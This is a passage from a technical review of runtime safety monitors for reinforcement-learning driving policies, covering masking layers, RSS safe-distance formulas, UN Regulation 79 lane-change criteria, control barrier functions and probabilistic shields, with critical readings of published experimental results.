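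With the layer active in testing, none of the policies caused a collision or violated the safe distance. The human drivers in the recordings did violate the safe distance, and the policies trained and tested without the layer violated it more. The lack of collisions and violations with the layer active is consistent with the proof but is a weak test of its assumptions. It mainly shows that the software worked and that no recorded driver broke the assumed limits in a way that caused a crash.

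The 0% collision rate covers only collisions that the controlled car caused, because the team excluded scenarios with any other collisions. A monitor that makes the car more cautious could lead to more rear-end collisions, and readers cannot tell from the published rates whether it did.

The network without memory reached its goal 22 percentage points less often with protection than without it, so Krasowski and colleagues are generous in describing the protected policies' performance as comparable to that of the unprotected ones. Slow driving is unlikely to explain the missed goals, because the protected cars drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers. Missed lane changes are a more plausible cause, since a car whose lane change is blocked may not get another chance in such a short scenario.

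The crossover tests separate the effect of the monitor itself from the effect of training with it. Policies trained without the monitor reached 87% of their goals when the team switched it on, eight to ten points less than with it off. The LSTM policy trained with the monitor did about as well, at 87.5%. The network without memory did 12 points worse when trained with the monitor than when the team added it after training. In this experiment, training with the monitor did not help a policy work better under it.

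When the layer was removed, the policies trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenarios, compared with about 1% for policies that had never had it. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the policies trained with the layer had never encountered dangerous situations or the large penalties that go with them. Masking prevents those encounters. If "change left" is available only when the gap is large enough, a policy can succeed by changing left whenever the command is available and the goal is on the left. It doesn't need to learn how large the gap has to be, and training never corrects the network's output for a masked command.

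This matters even if nobody intends to switch the monitor off. A sensor may miss a car, or the prediction limits may be too narrow, and the monitor will then approve a command it should have blocked. The policy may still avoid the lane change if it learned about short gaps from experience, but probably not if it was trained with the mask.

### Training with the monitor active

The monitor should be active during training on a real road because exploration would otherwise cause crashes. In a simulator, the reason to use it is faster learning. The protected policies in the 2020 study needed one million training steps, and the unprotected ones needed three million. Early in training, the unprotected policies changed lanes about five times per scenario and the protected ones about once. Both settled at about 0.2 lane changes per scenario, twice the rate of the human drivers.

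A monitor that replaces actions also raises a bookkeeping question that masking avoids. Suppose the policy proposes "change left", the monitor carries out "continue" instead, and the car earns a reward of 0.8. The learner can record this step in four ways, shown here with an illustrative penalty of 10 for an unsafe proposal:

| Which action gets the credit | What the learner records |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | "Change left" earned 0.8 |
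| The proposed action, with a penalty | "Change left" earned −9.2 |
| The executed action | "Continue" earned 0.8 |
| Both | "Change left" earned −9.2 and "continue" earned 0.8 |

Crediting the proposed action teaches the policy that an unsafe lane change is harmless, which is true only while the monitor is there to stop it. Adding a penalty discourages such proposals. Crediting the executed action correctly records what happened on the road. This works for Q-learning, which can learn from actions the policy did not choose, but PPO assumes that the recorded action came from the current policy, not the monitor.

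The survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared these options on two small control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. On the drone task, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and the reward was higher than the average for the unprotected policies. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but lowered performance with replacement. All the protected policies stayed safe in training, and replacement did better on average than projection or masking. Neither task involves other traffic, so the ranking may not carry over to lane changing. The low number of interventions is still encouraging because it means the policy itself proposed fewer unsafe actions.

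Other recent work supports training with a monitor more than the 2020 crossover tests do. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports better final performance, faster learning and less "chattering", the rapid back-and-forth that can occur when a policy and its monitor keep choosing conflicting actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a study of a drifting car, the monitor corrected the policy heavily at first and less as training went on. The policy also learned faster and earned more reward than one trained without the monitor.

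*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses the worry that a monitor permanently limits what the policy can learn. It treats the monitor as part of the environment and proves that a policy trained in that environment can still reach the best performance possible under the safety constraint. However, if an overcautious monitor rejects a usable gap, even the best policy under that monitor cannot use it.

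These findings apply to policies that keep their monitor, so they do not contradict the high collision rates after its removal. For a lane-change policy trained in simulation, the 2020 results favour training without the monitor and adding it for use on the road. The policy then has some ability to avoid collisions without the monitor, and in these tests policies trained this way reached no fewer goals. Replacing unsafe actions during training and penalising the policy for them might work as well, but the evidence for that comes from tests on pendulums and drones.

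### Free space in dense traffic

A monitor that allows for everything other cars could do requires a large gap. Suppose a car takes two seconds to change lanes at 30 m/s, the cars in the new lane drive at the same speed, and every car can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². If the controlled car holds its speed during the lane change and must still be able to stop behind the new leader, it needs 60 m ahead. It also needs at least 16 m behind, because the following car could gain that much by accelerating for two seconds. Including the controlled car's own length, the gap must be about 80 m, but in a lane carrying 1,800 cars an hour at that speed, cars are spaced only 60 m apart on average. Slowing down during the lane change reduces the space needed ahead but increases the space needed behind.

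Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their car drives more cautiously than human drivers in dense traffic, because the predicted regions leave it little free space. A human driver relies on the car behind to slow down a little, which the worst-case prediction does not assume. The loss of eight to ten points in goals reached was measured on recordings with low traffic density, so it would probably be larger on a crowded road.

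City traffic gives an idea of how large the cost can become. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, extended the safety layer to junctions. They work with a simplified set of invariably safe states, which makes the check faster. A car at position $s$ with speed $v$ belongs to this set if

$$s \le s_j - d_{\text{safe}}(v, j) \ \text{ for every car } j \text{ ahead in the lane}, \qquad v \le v_{\max}$$

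where $s_j$ is the predicted position of car $j$, $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe distance to it and $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit. For a lane change, the whole planned path has to satisfy the condition for the cars ahead in the current lane and also pass a check against all the cars in the new lane. Each plan covers 0.4 seconds and ends with one of two emergency manoeuvres. The car either brakes to a standstill or, if it is crossing a junction, accelerates until it is clear and then brakes. Unlike in the motorway study, the car can abandon a lane change that has become unsafe.

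A second check keeps the car out of a junction whenever another car could occupy the same space. The team trained and tested policies with both checks, with one of them and with neither, using recordings from three junctions in Aachen. Each cell gives the goals reached in the test scenarios, with the collision rate in brackets:

| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
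| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Only the full safety layer eliminated collisions caused by the controlled car, but the car then missed its goal in at least 70% of scenarios. The team attributes this to the cautious parameters that the guarantee requires, and expects more detailed traffic rules to help by narrowing down what other drivers may do. Used on its own, the lane check reduced collisions and helped the car reach its goal more often at two of the three junctions, presumably because the policy had fewer bad options to explore. At the third, Heckstraße, it did slightly worse on both counts.

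These scenarios were also easier than real city driving. The team left out pedestrians, cyclists and drives that did not begin in an invariably safe state. They also dropped a fourth, more complex junction because the protected car mostly stopped there.

### Whether a less cautious prediction would do

A monitor can recover some space by checking the manoeuvre only against the most likely movements of other cars. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) compared this with set-based prediction in the simulator highway-env. Its driver is a large language model rather than a reinforcement-learning policy. The model ranks three combinations of a speed command and a lane command, and the monitor accepts the highest-ranked one that passes. If none passes, the car brakes. The comparison is still relevant because the monitor does not depend on how the driver generates its proposals.

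The monitor works somewhat differently from the 2020 one. For each proposed command, it computes all the states that the controlled car could reach while carrying it out, then removes those that overlap another car's predicted region. The command passes if at least one state remains at every time step. This avoids depending on a limited number of sampled paths, but the computed region is slightly larger than the one the car can really reach. Overestimating is cautious when predicting other cars, but here it could let a command pass even though the small region left contains no path that the car can drive. The monitor therefore also computes an emergency path.

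Lin and colleagues ran 30 six-second drives in each of three traffic settings. Between 73% and 83% of the drives were collision-free with most-likely predictions, compared with all of them with set-based prediction. In completed drives, the car covered 1% to 12% less distance with set-based prediction and spent a similar share of time steps in emergency braking (4% to 8%, compared with about 7%). This suggests that set-based prediction is worth the reduction in distance, at least in this simulator.

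Two features of the test make the result look better than it is. The set-based check predicted only 1.6 seconds ahead, which kept the predicted regions small, while the other check predicted 3 seconds ahead. The 90 collision-free drives used just ten random seeds per setting, each repeated three times. Even if all 90 were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the collision rate at about 3%.

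Adding German traffic rules to the check, including the safe distance to the car ahead, raised emergency braking to about a quarter of all time steps. Most drives in the simulator start with the controlled car too close to the car ahead, so it had to brake hard first. In one city example, the rules conflicted. The car could not restore its safe distance without breaking the rule against braking hard for no reason, and no regular command passed the check.

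### Computing time

The 2020 paper reports that training with the safety layer took 16 times as long as training without it. Each training step took an average of 5.46 seconds with the layer and 0.112 seconds without, a ratio of about 49. The paper does not explain why the two ratios differ. The protected policies probably needed only a third as many steps, since a third of 49 is roughly 16. Even with faster learning, training took longer overall. One million steps of 5.46 seconds would take 63 days if run one after another, although PPO can train on many simulations in parallel.

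The monitor was too slow to run in a car because checking one decision took about twice as long as the 2.7 seconds of driving the check covered. The team attributes the delay to generating every possible path and comparing each with the predicted regions. They call for a more efficient implementation.

Later versions are far faster. The urban study trained for 500,000 steps in about 24 hours on a single processor thread, or 0.17 seconds per step, with up to 63 commands to check, though the two studies may not count steps in the same way. Lin and colleagues report that verifying a decision took an average of 0.033 seconds on a desktop computer. They used the recorded paths of the other cars, so this figure probably excludes the time needed for a set-based prediction. Even so, computing time no longer looks like the main obstacle for a policy that decides once a second.

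### Choosing among the safe actions

A faster monitor could also use the time saved to find a better substitute when it rejects a command. Most monitors use a fixed fallback or a random safe action, regardless of how it affects the rest of the trip. For example, a fallback cruise control that stays in its lane may keep the car behind a slow lorry even if slowing slightly would bring it level with a usable gap.

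In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) simulate several steps ahead, including the monitor's own corrections, and use the results to update the Q-values around the current state. The controller then takes the safe action that looks best over those steps.

The idea was tested on small grids in which a policy had to reach a goal. After training, new obstacles were placed across the route the policy had learned, and without protection it ran into them. A monitor that replaced each unsafe move with "stop" prevented the collision but left the policy permanently stuck. Looking one step further ahead was enough to find another route, on average about 6% longer than the shortest one. In a second grid, where a gate opened after three steps, stopping and waiting was the best choice.

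The obstacles in these tests do not move, so the tests represent traffic poorly. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle able to move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of their grid. A planner that has to avoid all 25 has little room left to look for a better route, and the lane-change monitor has the same problem in dense traffic.

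## Checks by distance rules and risk limits

A monitor can use less computation than worst-case prediction by computing one number, such as a required gap or a crash probability, and comparing it with a limit. Such monitors also let the controlled car use more gaps in traffic, but each one either relies on stronger assumptions about other drivers or doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid collisions.

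### A minimum gap

The short-range check in the motorway policy of Nageshrao and colleagues is a single inequality. For a neighbouring car at distance $d$, closing at speed $v$, the check passes if

$$d - T_{\min}\, v > d_{\min}$$

with $T_{\min}$ = 3 s and $d_{\min}$ = 15 m. A car that closes at 10 m/s must therefore be more than 45 m away. For a lane change, the monitor applies the rule to the car ahead and to the front and rear cars in the target lane, and it keeps doing so during the manoeuvre. If the rule fails, the controlled car stays in its lane or steers back.

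Within a lane, the monitor intervenes when the gap is smaller than the rule requires and the controlled car is faster than the car ahead. It then chooses the speed command based on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The car brakes hard at 2 seconds or less, brakes normally between 2 and 3 seconds, and otherwise keeps its speed.

The rule ignores how fast the two cars are travelling, so at equal speeds 15 m is always enough. At 30 m/s that is half a second of driving. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, 20 m apart, and the car ahead starts to brake at 4 m/s², the hardest braking in the paper's simulator. With one decision per second, the rules give:

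| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Monitor's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 0 m/s | none | None, because the gap passes |
| 1 s | 18 m | 4 m/s | 4.5 s | Keep speed |
| 2 s | 12 m | 8 m/s | 1.5 s | Brake hard |
| 3.5 s | 0 m | 8 m/s | 0 s | Collision |

After the first second, both cars brake equally hard, so the closing speed stays at 8 m/s until they collide. If applied literally, the rule would even make the monitor overrule a policy that chose to brake at 1 s. The rule is sensible for ordinary traffic, but it does not come with a proof of safety.

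The check's clearest benefit came in training, which settled after about 2,000 episodes, whereas without the check the policy never learned to drive decently and always ended up in a collision. The learner recorded each rejected action as if it had caused a crash, so the policy also learned to avoid such actions. When Nageshrao and colleagues kept retraining the finished policy on newly rejected actions, the check intervened less and less but never stopped entirely. They suspect that the remaining interventions come from the network's approximation errors and the rigidity of the rule. The policy that caused 45 to 69 crashes per million drives in Zhang and colleagues' ordinary traffic had this check switched on.

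### Learning to look further ahead

Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), a team overlapping with the previous one, kept the gap rule and added a prediction in their follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*. They argue that a fixed rule can miss dangers, because drivers behave so differently, and can also restrict the car needlessly. They first trained a policy without the prediction and recorded its drives. They then trained a recurrent network on these recordings to predict future situations from a sequence of past situations and actions.

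They then trained a new policy. If any predicted situation broke the gap rule, the learner recorded a large penalty for the current action and excluded any later reward. Half of every training batch came from these penalised moments. A cut-in that leads to a short gap a few seconds later is therefore penalised immediately, even if no crash follows.

In 3,000 test drives, the policy trained this way had clearly fewer collisions than one trained with the gap rule alone. It still had some collisions, and more in denser traffic. The published algorithm uses the prediction only to change the reward, so the prediction doesn't block any actions on the road. The recurrent network was trained only on simulated drivers around one earlier policy, so its predictions for other traffic may be poor.

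### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A distance rule can support a proof if it accounts for how both cars brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed such a rule at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. RSS aims for a car that never causes a collision and can absorb other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It formalises five rules of common sense:

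- Do not hit the car ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid a collision whenever you can do so without causing another.

For a follower at speed $v_r$ and a leader at speed $v_f$, the lengthways safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\text{gentle}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{hard}}}\right\}$$

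Here $\rho$ is the follower's response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, $b_{\text{gentle}}$ is the minimum braking it must apply afterwards, and $b_{\text{hard}}$ is the hardest braking assumed for the leader. Unlike the basic safe-distance formula, RSS accounts for the possibility that the follower is still accelerating when the leader brakes, and that it then brakes less hard.

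A controlled car travelling at 25 m/s might change into a lane where another car is approaching from behind at 35 m/s. If the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 1 s and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the controlled car brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap is 35 + 1.5 + 120.3 − 39.1 = 117.8 m. These constants are illustrative, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. The gap falls to 88 m if the rear driver must brake at 8 m/s², and rises to 178 m if 4 m/s² is enough.

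RSS also restricts what a follower may do when the gap becomes too short. For the first $\rho$ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than $a_{\text{acc}}$. It must then brake at $b_{\text{gentle}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that this follower never hits the leader takes each dangerous moment in turn. When the gap first stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the prescribed response, so the response ends without contact, either at a safe gap or at a standstill. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment in the drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the longitudinal part with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion.

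When several cars are nearby, the controlled car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and follows the strictest. This takes little computation, and the limits cannot conflict because RSS never requires a car to speed up to get away from a follower. If it did, a car with a fast follower and a braking leader could be required to speed up and slow down at the same time.

The proof covers a leader that brakes no harder than $b_{\text{hard}}$ and does not reverse. Raising $b_{\text{hard}}$ covers more drivers but requires the car to keep a larger gap. If $b_{\text{hard}}$ were infinite, the car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and, with the constants above, keep 122 m away at 30 m/s.

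RSS guarantees that there are no collisions if every driver follows it, so safety in a lane change also depends on other drivers. The controlled car can leave the rear driver enough room, but only the rear driver can brake the car behind. If that driver fails to respond, RSS assigns them the blame but does not prevent the crash. The worst-case monitor similarly leaves following drivers responsible for their own distance.

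### The sideways distance

Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side, far closer than any lengthways safe distance. RSS therefore treats a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. For the sideways distance, it assumes that both cars drift towards each other with the largest expected sideways acceleration $a_s$ during the response time, then slow their sideways movement at a rate $b_s$. At the end, a small margin $\mu$ must remain between them. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the speeds at which the two cars move towards each other, the condition is

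$$d_{\text{side}} \ge \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[\frac{u_i + u_i'}{2}\,\rho + \frac{(u_i')^2}{2\,b_s}\right], \qquad u_i' = u_i + \rho\, a_s$$

A controlled car moving sideways at 0.7 m/s needs a sideways distance of about 1.5 m from a neighbour with no sideways speed (again with illustrative values, $\rho$ = 1 s, $a_s$ = 0.2 m/s², $b_s$ = 0.8 m/s² and $\mu$ = 0.1 m). The controlled car accounts for 1.31 m of this and its neighbour for 0.13 m. Two cars 1.9 m wide, centred in adjacent 3.6 m lanes, are 1.7 m apart, so the distance is too short once the controlled car has moved 20 cm at that speed. The lengthways gaps in the new lane therefore have to be safe almost from the start of the manoeuvre.

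The right response depends on whether the sideways or the lengthwise distance became too short last. A car that drifts towards another already alongside has to stop drifting, while a car that closes in on another in the same lane has to brake. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* uses both distances to analyse emergency swerves.

### A test of RSS as a runtime monitor

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues at the University of Bergamo used the longitudinal RSS distance to monitor a DQN driving a car in highway-env. When the gap to the car ahead falls to that distance, the monitor replaces the policy's action with "slower". Some versions also make the car speed up when the gap is long, or move right when the right lane is free. The team used two pre-trained policies for each road, one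 trained to avoid collisions and one rewarded for causing them.

Each drive lasted up to 100 seconds. The crashes, added up over policies that decided once or twice a second, were:

| Road and policy | Crashes without the monitor | Crashes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| One lane, ordinary | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| One lane, hostile | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Three lanes, ordinary | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
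| Three lanes, hostile | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

In the main result, the monitor reduced crashes from 210 to one, but most of the crashes it prevented involved policies trained to crash. Preventing them is good evidence that the monitor does not depend on a well-behaved policy. With the ordinary policy on three lanes, the monitor prevented ten crashes, and 100 drives without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence.

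Bombarda and colleagues traced the single crash to the car's limited view. The monitor receives data on only the four nearest vehicles ahead, in any lane, so it detected the vehicle in the car's own lane too late. With two decisions a second, the crash did not recur in 100 drives. Before the tests, the team also proved properties of the monitor's rules, for example that a gap below the RSS distance always leads to the command "slower". These proofs don't establish that the command prevents a collision, which depends on the traffic and on what the car can see.

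The test provides little evidence about lane changes. The monitor switches off while the car changes lanes and resumes when the car is straight in its new lane. It omits the sideways distance because the simulator's specification lacks some of the necessary constants. It counts the right lane as free if no car would be visible ahead there, without checking for a car approaching from behind. Since moving right takes priority over slowing down, the monitor itself could cause a dangerous lane change. On the three-lane road, it replaced nearly half of the policy's actions, partly for speed and lane discipline.

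A stricter version of the monitor, which always kept enough distance for the worst case of a stationary car ahead, brought the ordinary single-lane policy almost to a standstill. The car covered 80 m or less in 100 seconds, compared with nearly 1 km without the monitor. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds to compute, so computing time was not an obstacle.

### The UN rule for automated lane changes

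UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also requires a critical distance to a car approaching in the target lane. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the regulation's first version allowed automated driving up to 60 km/h within one lane, and the next version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. The UN's vehicle forum adopted that change in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, and the database's entry *UN R79* (2017) records the proposal to add lane changes that the driver initiates and the car carries out.

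Regulation 79 treats a lane change as critical if the approaching car would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to stay at least one second's travel behind the controlled car. With $v_r$ for the speed of the approaching car and $v_c$ for that of the controlled car, the critical distance is

$$S = (v_r - v_c)\,t_B + \frac{(v_r - v_c)^2}{2a} + v_c\, t_G$$

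where $t_B$ = 0.4 s, $a$ = 3 m/s² and $t_G$ = 1 s. At 35 m/s and 25 m/s, the approaching car gains 4 m before it brakes and 16.7 m while it brakes, and 25 m must remain. The gap therefore has to be at least 45.7 m. This figure leaves out a tolerance for critical situations that the forum added later, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021).

The distance rules in this chapter give very different answers for the same lane change:

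| Rule | Gap behind if the rear car drives at 35 m/s and the controlled car at 25 m/s | Gap behind if both drive at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safe distance (11.5 m/s², 0.32 s) | 37.3 m | 8.0 m |
| Minimum-gap rule (3 s, 15 m) | 45.0 m | 15.0 m |
| UN Regulation 79 | 45.7 m | 25.0 m |
| RSS with the constants above | 117.8 m | 52.8 m |

The UN rule assumes that the rear driver will brake moderately and that the controlled car will hold its speed. It leaves some margin for a slow reaction. If the rear driver starts to brake after 1.5 seconds instead of 0.4, the cars still end up 14 m apart.

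It does not cover an emergency stop just after the lane change. If the controlled car cuts in 45.7 m ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 39 m. A rear driver travelling at 35 m/s who reacts after one second has about 50 m left to stop and would need to brake at 12.3 m/s². That is harder than even the 11.5 m/s² that Krasowski and colleagues assume. RSS requires a much longer gap in order to cover this case.

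The UN criterion limits how much a lane change may inconvenience the driver behind, while RSS requires enough room to avoid a collision under the worst braking that it defines as reasonable. Human drivers often leave less than even the UN distance, making lane changes that Regulation 157 would forbid, especially when traffic flow breaks down.

### Correcting an action with a barrier function

The distance rules above accept or reject a command. A control barrier function can instead adjust the acceleration or steering by just enough to keep the car safe. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the situation $x$ that is zero or positive when the situation is safe and negative when it is not. The control input $u$ must then satisfy

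$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the car starts safe and always satisfies the inequality, $h$ never becomes negative.

Take a rule that the car must stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. With gap $d$, own speed $v$ and leader's speed $v_l$, the barrier function is $h = d - 1.5v$. Its rate of change is $v_l - v - 1.5u$, where $u$ is now the car's acceleration, so the inequality becomes

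$$u \le \frac{v_l - v + \alpha\,(d - 1.5v)}{1.5}$$

At 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s, with $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Gap | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration | If the policy requests 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 m | 1.7 m/s² | The car accelerates at 1 m/s² |
| 50 m | 5 m | −1.7 m/s² | The car brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0 m | −3.3 m/s² | The car brakes at 3.3 m/s² |

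The filter minimises $(u - u_{\text{policy}})^2$ subject to the inequality, which gives the permitted input closest to the one the policy requested. When the filter handles several neighbours and controls steering as well as speed, it applies one inequality per neighbour, and a standard optimisation program can usually find the closest input within milliseconds.

The guarantee holds only if the car can brake as hard as the inequality requires. If the leader in the last row suddenly slowed to 10 m/s, the controlled car would have to brake at 13.3 m/s², which few cars can do. A better barrier function would include the stopping distances of both cars, much as RSS does, but would then need RSS's assumptions about how hard the leader can brake. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how the car responds to its controls.

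Masking removes an action such as "change left" before the policy chooses, so the car either carries out the manoeuvre or never starts it. A barrier filter usually comes after the low-level controller and corrects its output, for example by trimming the acceleration or sideways speed during a lane change. This preserves more of the policy's chosen action, but making the smallest correction at each instant does not always produce a sensible manoeuvre. A filter that reduces the sideways speed to zero halfway across could leave the car straddling the lane line and blocking two lanes. A monitor that tracks the whole manoeuvre would have the car finish the change or return to its original lane.

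### Limits on the probability of a crash

A monitor that rejected every action with any risk of a crash would reject almost every action. Probabilistic shields ("shield" is often used to mean a safety layer) therefore reject an action only when its computed crash probability is too high. They need a model with a finite number of situations and the probability of each outcome of each action. From this model, the shield can compute the probability of a crash after an action if the car drives as safely as possible from then on.

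A common version, the $\delta$-shield, compares that probability with the lowest one achievable from the current situation. With $\delta$ = 0.5, it permits any action that at most doubles the risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that such a shield guarantees no overall level of safety. Their counterexample translates into a drive with two optional cut-ins, each with a 10% chance of a crash, followed by a motorway exit with an unavoidable 10% chance. (Real risks would be far smaller.) The drive has a crash limit of 20%:

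| Cut-ins taken | Total crash probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Yes |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | Yes |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% | No |

Taking either cut-in raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. This is less than double, so the $\delta$-shield permits both, and the drive exceeds its risk limit. Whether the second cut-in is acceptable depends on whether the car took the first, which the $\delta$-shield does not track.

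Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are cases in which no shield, even one with a memory, can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a slow lorry appears in half of all drives and a merging car in the other half. In each situation a risky manoeuvre has a 2% chance of a crash and waiting has none, and the limit is 1%. A policy that takes the risk in only one of the two situations crashes in 1% of drives, which is within the limit. A policy that takes it in both crashes in 2%. During a drive with a lorry, the shield can't distinguish a policy that takes the risk only with lorries from one that takes it in both situations, because nothing in that drive shows what the policy would have done with a merging car. A shield that permits both manoeuvres lets the policy that takes both risks exceed the limit, and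 a shield that blocks either manoeuvre interferes with a safe policy.

The paper offers two simple compromises. One is an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have driven as safely as possible in the situations that did not arise. It adds up the extra risk taken so far and blocks any further risk that would take the total past the limit. In the example with two cut-ins, it permits the first, which uses 9 of the 10 percentage points available, and blocks the second. In the lorry example, it permits both risky manoeuvres because each alone uses exactly the 1% available, and the crash rate reaches twice the limit.

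A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything that has not been observed. It blocks the first cut-in but permits the second, because by then the car has driven more safely than it would have under the worst policy. It guarantees that every policy stays within the risk limit. In the lorry example, however, it blocks both manoeuvres although it could safely permit one of them. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as shields that allow no avoidable risk, while optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

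The third approach starts by permitting only the safest actions and adds others one at a time from a record of past decisions. After each addition, a program recalculates the worst crash probability that any policy could reach under the shield, and drops the addition if that probability exceeds the limit. The order matters, because permitting the manoeuvre around the lorry leaves no risk allowance for the merging car. The shield can also be extended while in use, but only between drives, because adding permissions during a drive can break the limit even though each successive shield is safe by itself. These shields keep the guarantee and permit considerably more than the pessimistic one, but they may need a very large record of decisions.

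All the guarantees hold within the model. For a lane-change policy, someone has to estimate the probability that the driver behind will close a gap. If the estimate is ten times too low, the real crash rate can be far higher than the limit. The limit is also an average over drives, like the cost budgets used in training, but unlike them it holds for any policy under the shield, however badly trained.

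### A risk budget for each drive

The Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), which Tomashevskiy published in May 2026, does without crash probabilities. It gives each drive a budget $B$ for a safety cost, which rises as the controlled car gets close to other vehicles. At step $t$ of a drive with $T$ steps, with $C_t$ already spent, the limit for the next action is

$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t + \epsilon}\; g$$

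The fraction is the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The factor $g$ is between 0 and 1 and shrinks in dense traffic or when the density changes suddenly. If the cost of the policy's action is within the limit, the car carries out that action. Otherwise, the monitor replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted proximity risk.

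With a budget of 2 for a drive of 40 steps, the first limit in light traffic is 0.05. If the car uses 0.01 per step, it has 1.8 left after 20 steps and the limit has risen to 0.09. In dense traffic with $g$ = 0.5, the limit at that point would be 0.045.

If every action stays within its limit, the fraction never falls, because no step uses more than its equal share of the remaining budget. Only the traffic factor can then tighten the limit, contrary to the paper's claim that the limit tightens as the budget runs down. If a car drives cautiously, its unused budget also raises the limit for later steps. After 39 steps at 0.01 each, the limit for the last step is 1.61, over 30 times the limit for the first step, so the budget does not prevent a single very risky action late in the drive.

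Tomashevskiy tested the monitor with a DQN on four highway-env tasks, each in unchanged traffic and in three degrees of altered traffic. The same trained policy drove with and without the monitor. The average collision rates were:

| Task | DQN alone | With CPSS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 | 89.3% |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 | 94.1% |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 | 83.8% |
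| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 | 96.3% |
| Average | 0.0822 | 0.0069 | 91.6% |

On the highway, the monitored car still crashed in about one drive in 196. The monitor was designed for unfamiliar traffic, but its results there were weaker than its averages. In merging, the collision rate with CPSS rose from 0.05% in unchanged traffic to 1.98% in the most altered traffic, where the DQN alone crashed in only 2.54% of drives. The 2.54% figure is odd, since the same DQN crashed in 19.9% of drives in less altered traffic. The experiments used few random seeds, and many of the standard deviations are larger than the corresponding rates, so the results for single conditions are unreliable.

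The experiment can't show whether the adjustable limit helps. CPSS is meant to improve on monitors with a fixed threshold, but the experiment compares it only with having no monitor. A plain minimum-gap rule might have prevented as many crashes. The paper also reports no speeds, completed merges or intervention rates, so we don't know how much the monitor reduces the car's usefulness. Its theoretical bound on lost reward covers only the reward lost at the moment of each intervention. A car that misses a gap may lose much more by staying behind a slow lorry for the next minute.

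The monitored car generally drove closer to other vehicles than the unmonitored one, with a minimum distance of 11.5 m on the highway instead of 13.9 m. Tomashevskiy interprets this as a sign that the monitor is selective and doesn't simply enforce long gaps. This is possible, but the paper lists the same distances under average traffic changes in one table and under high traffic changes in another.

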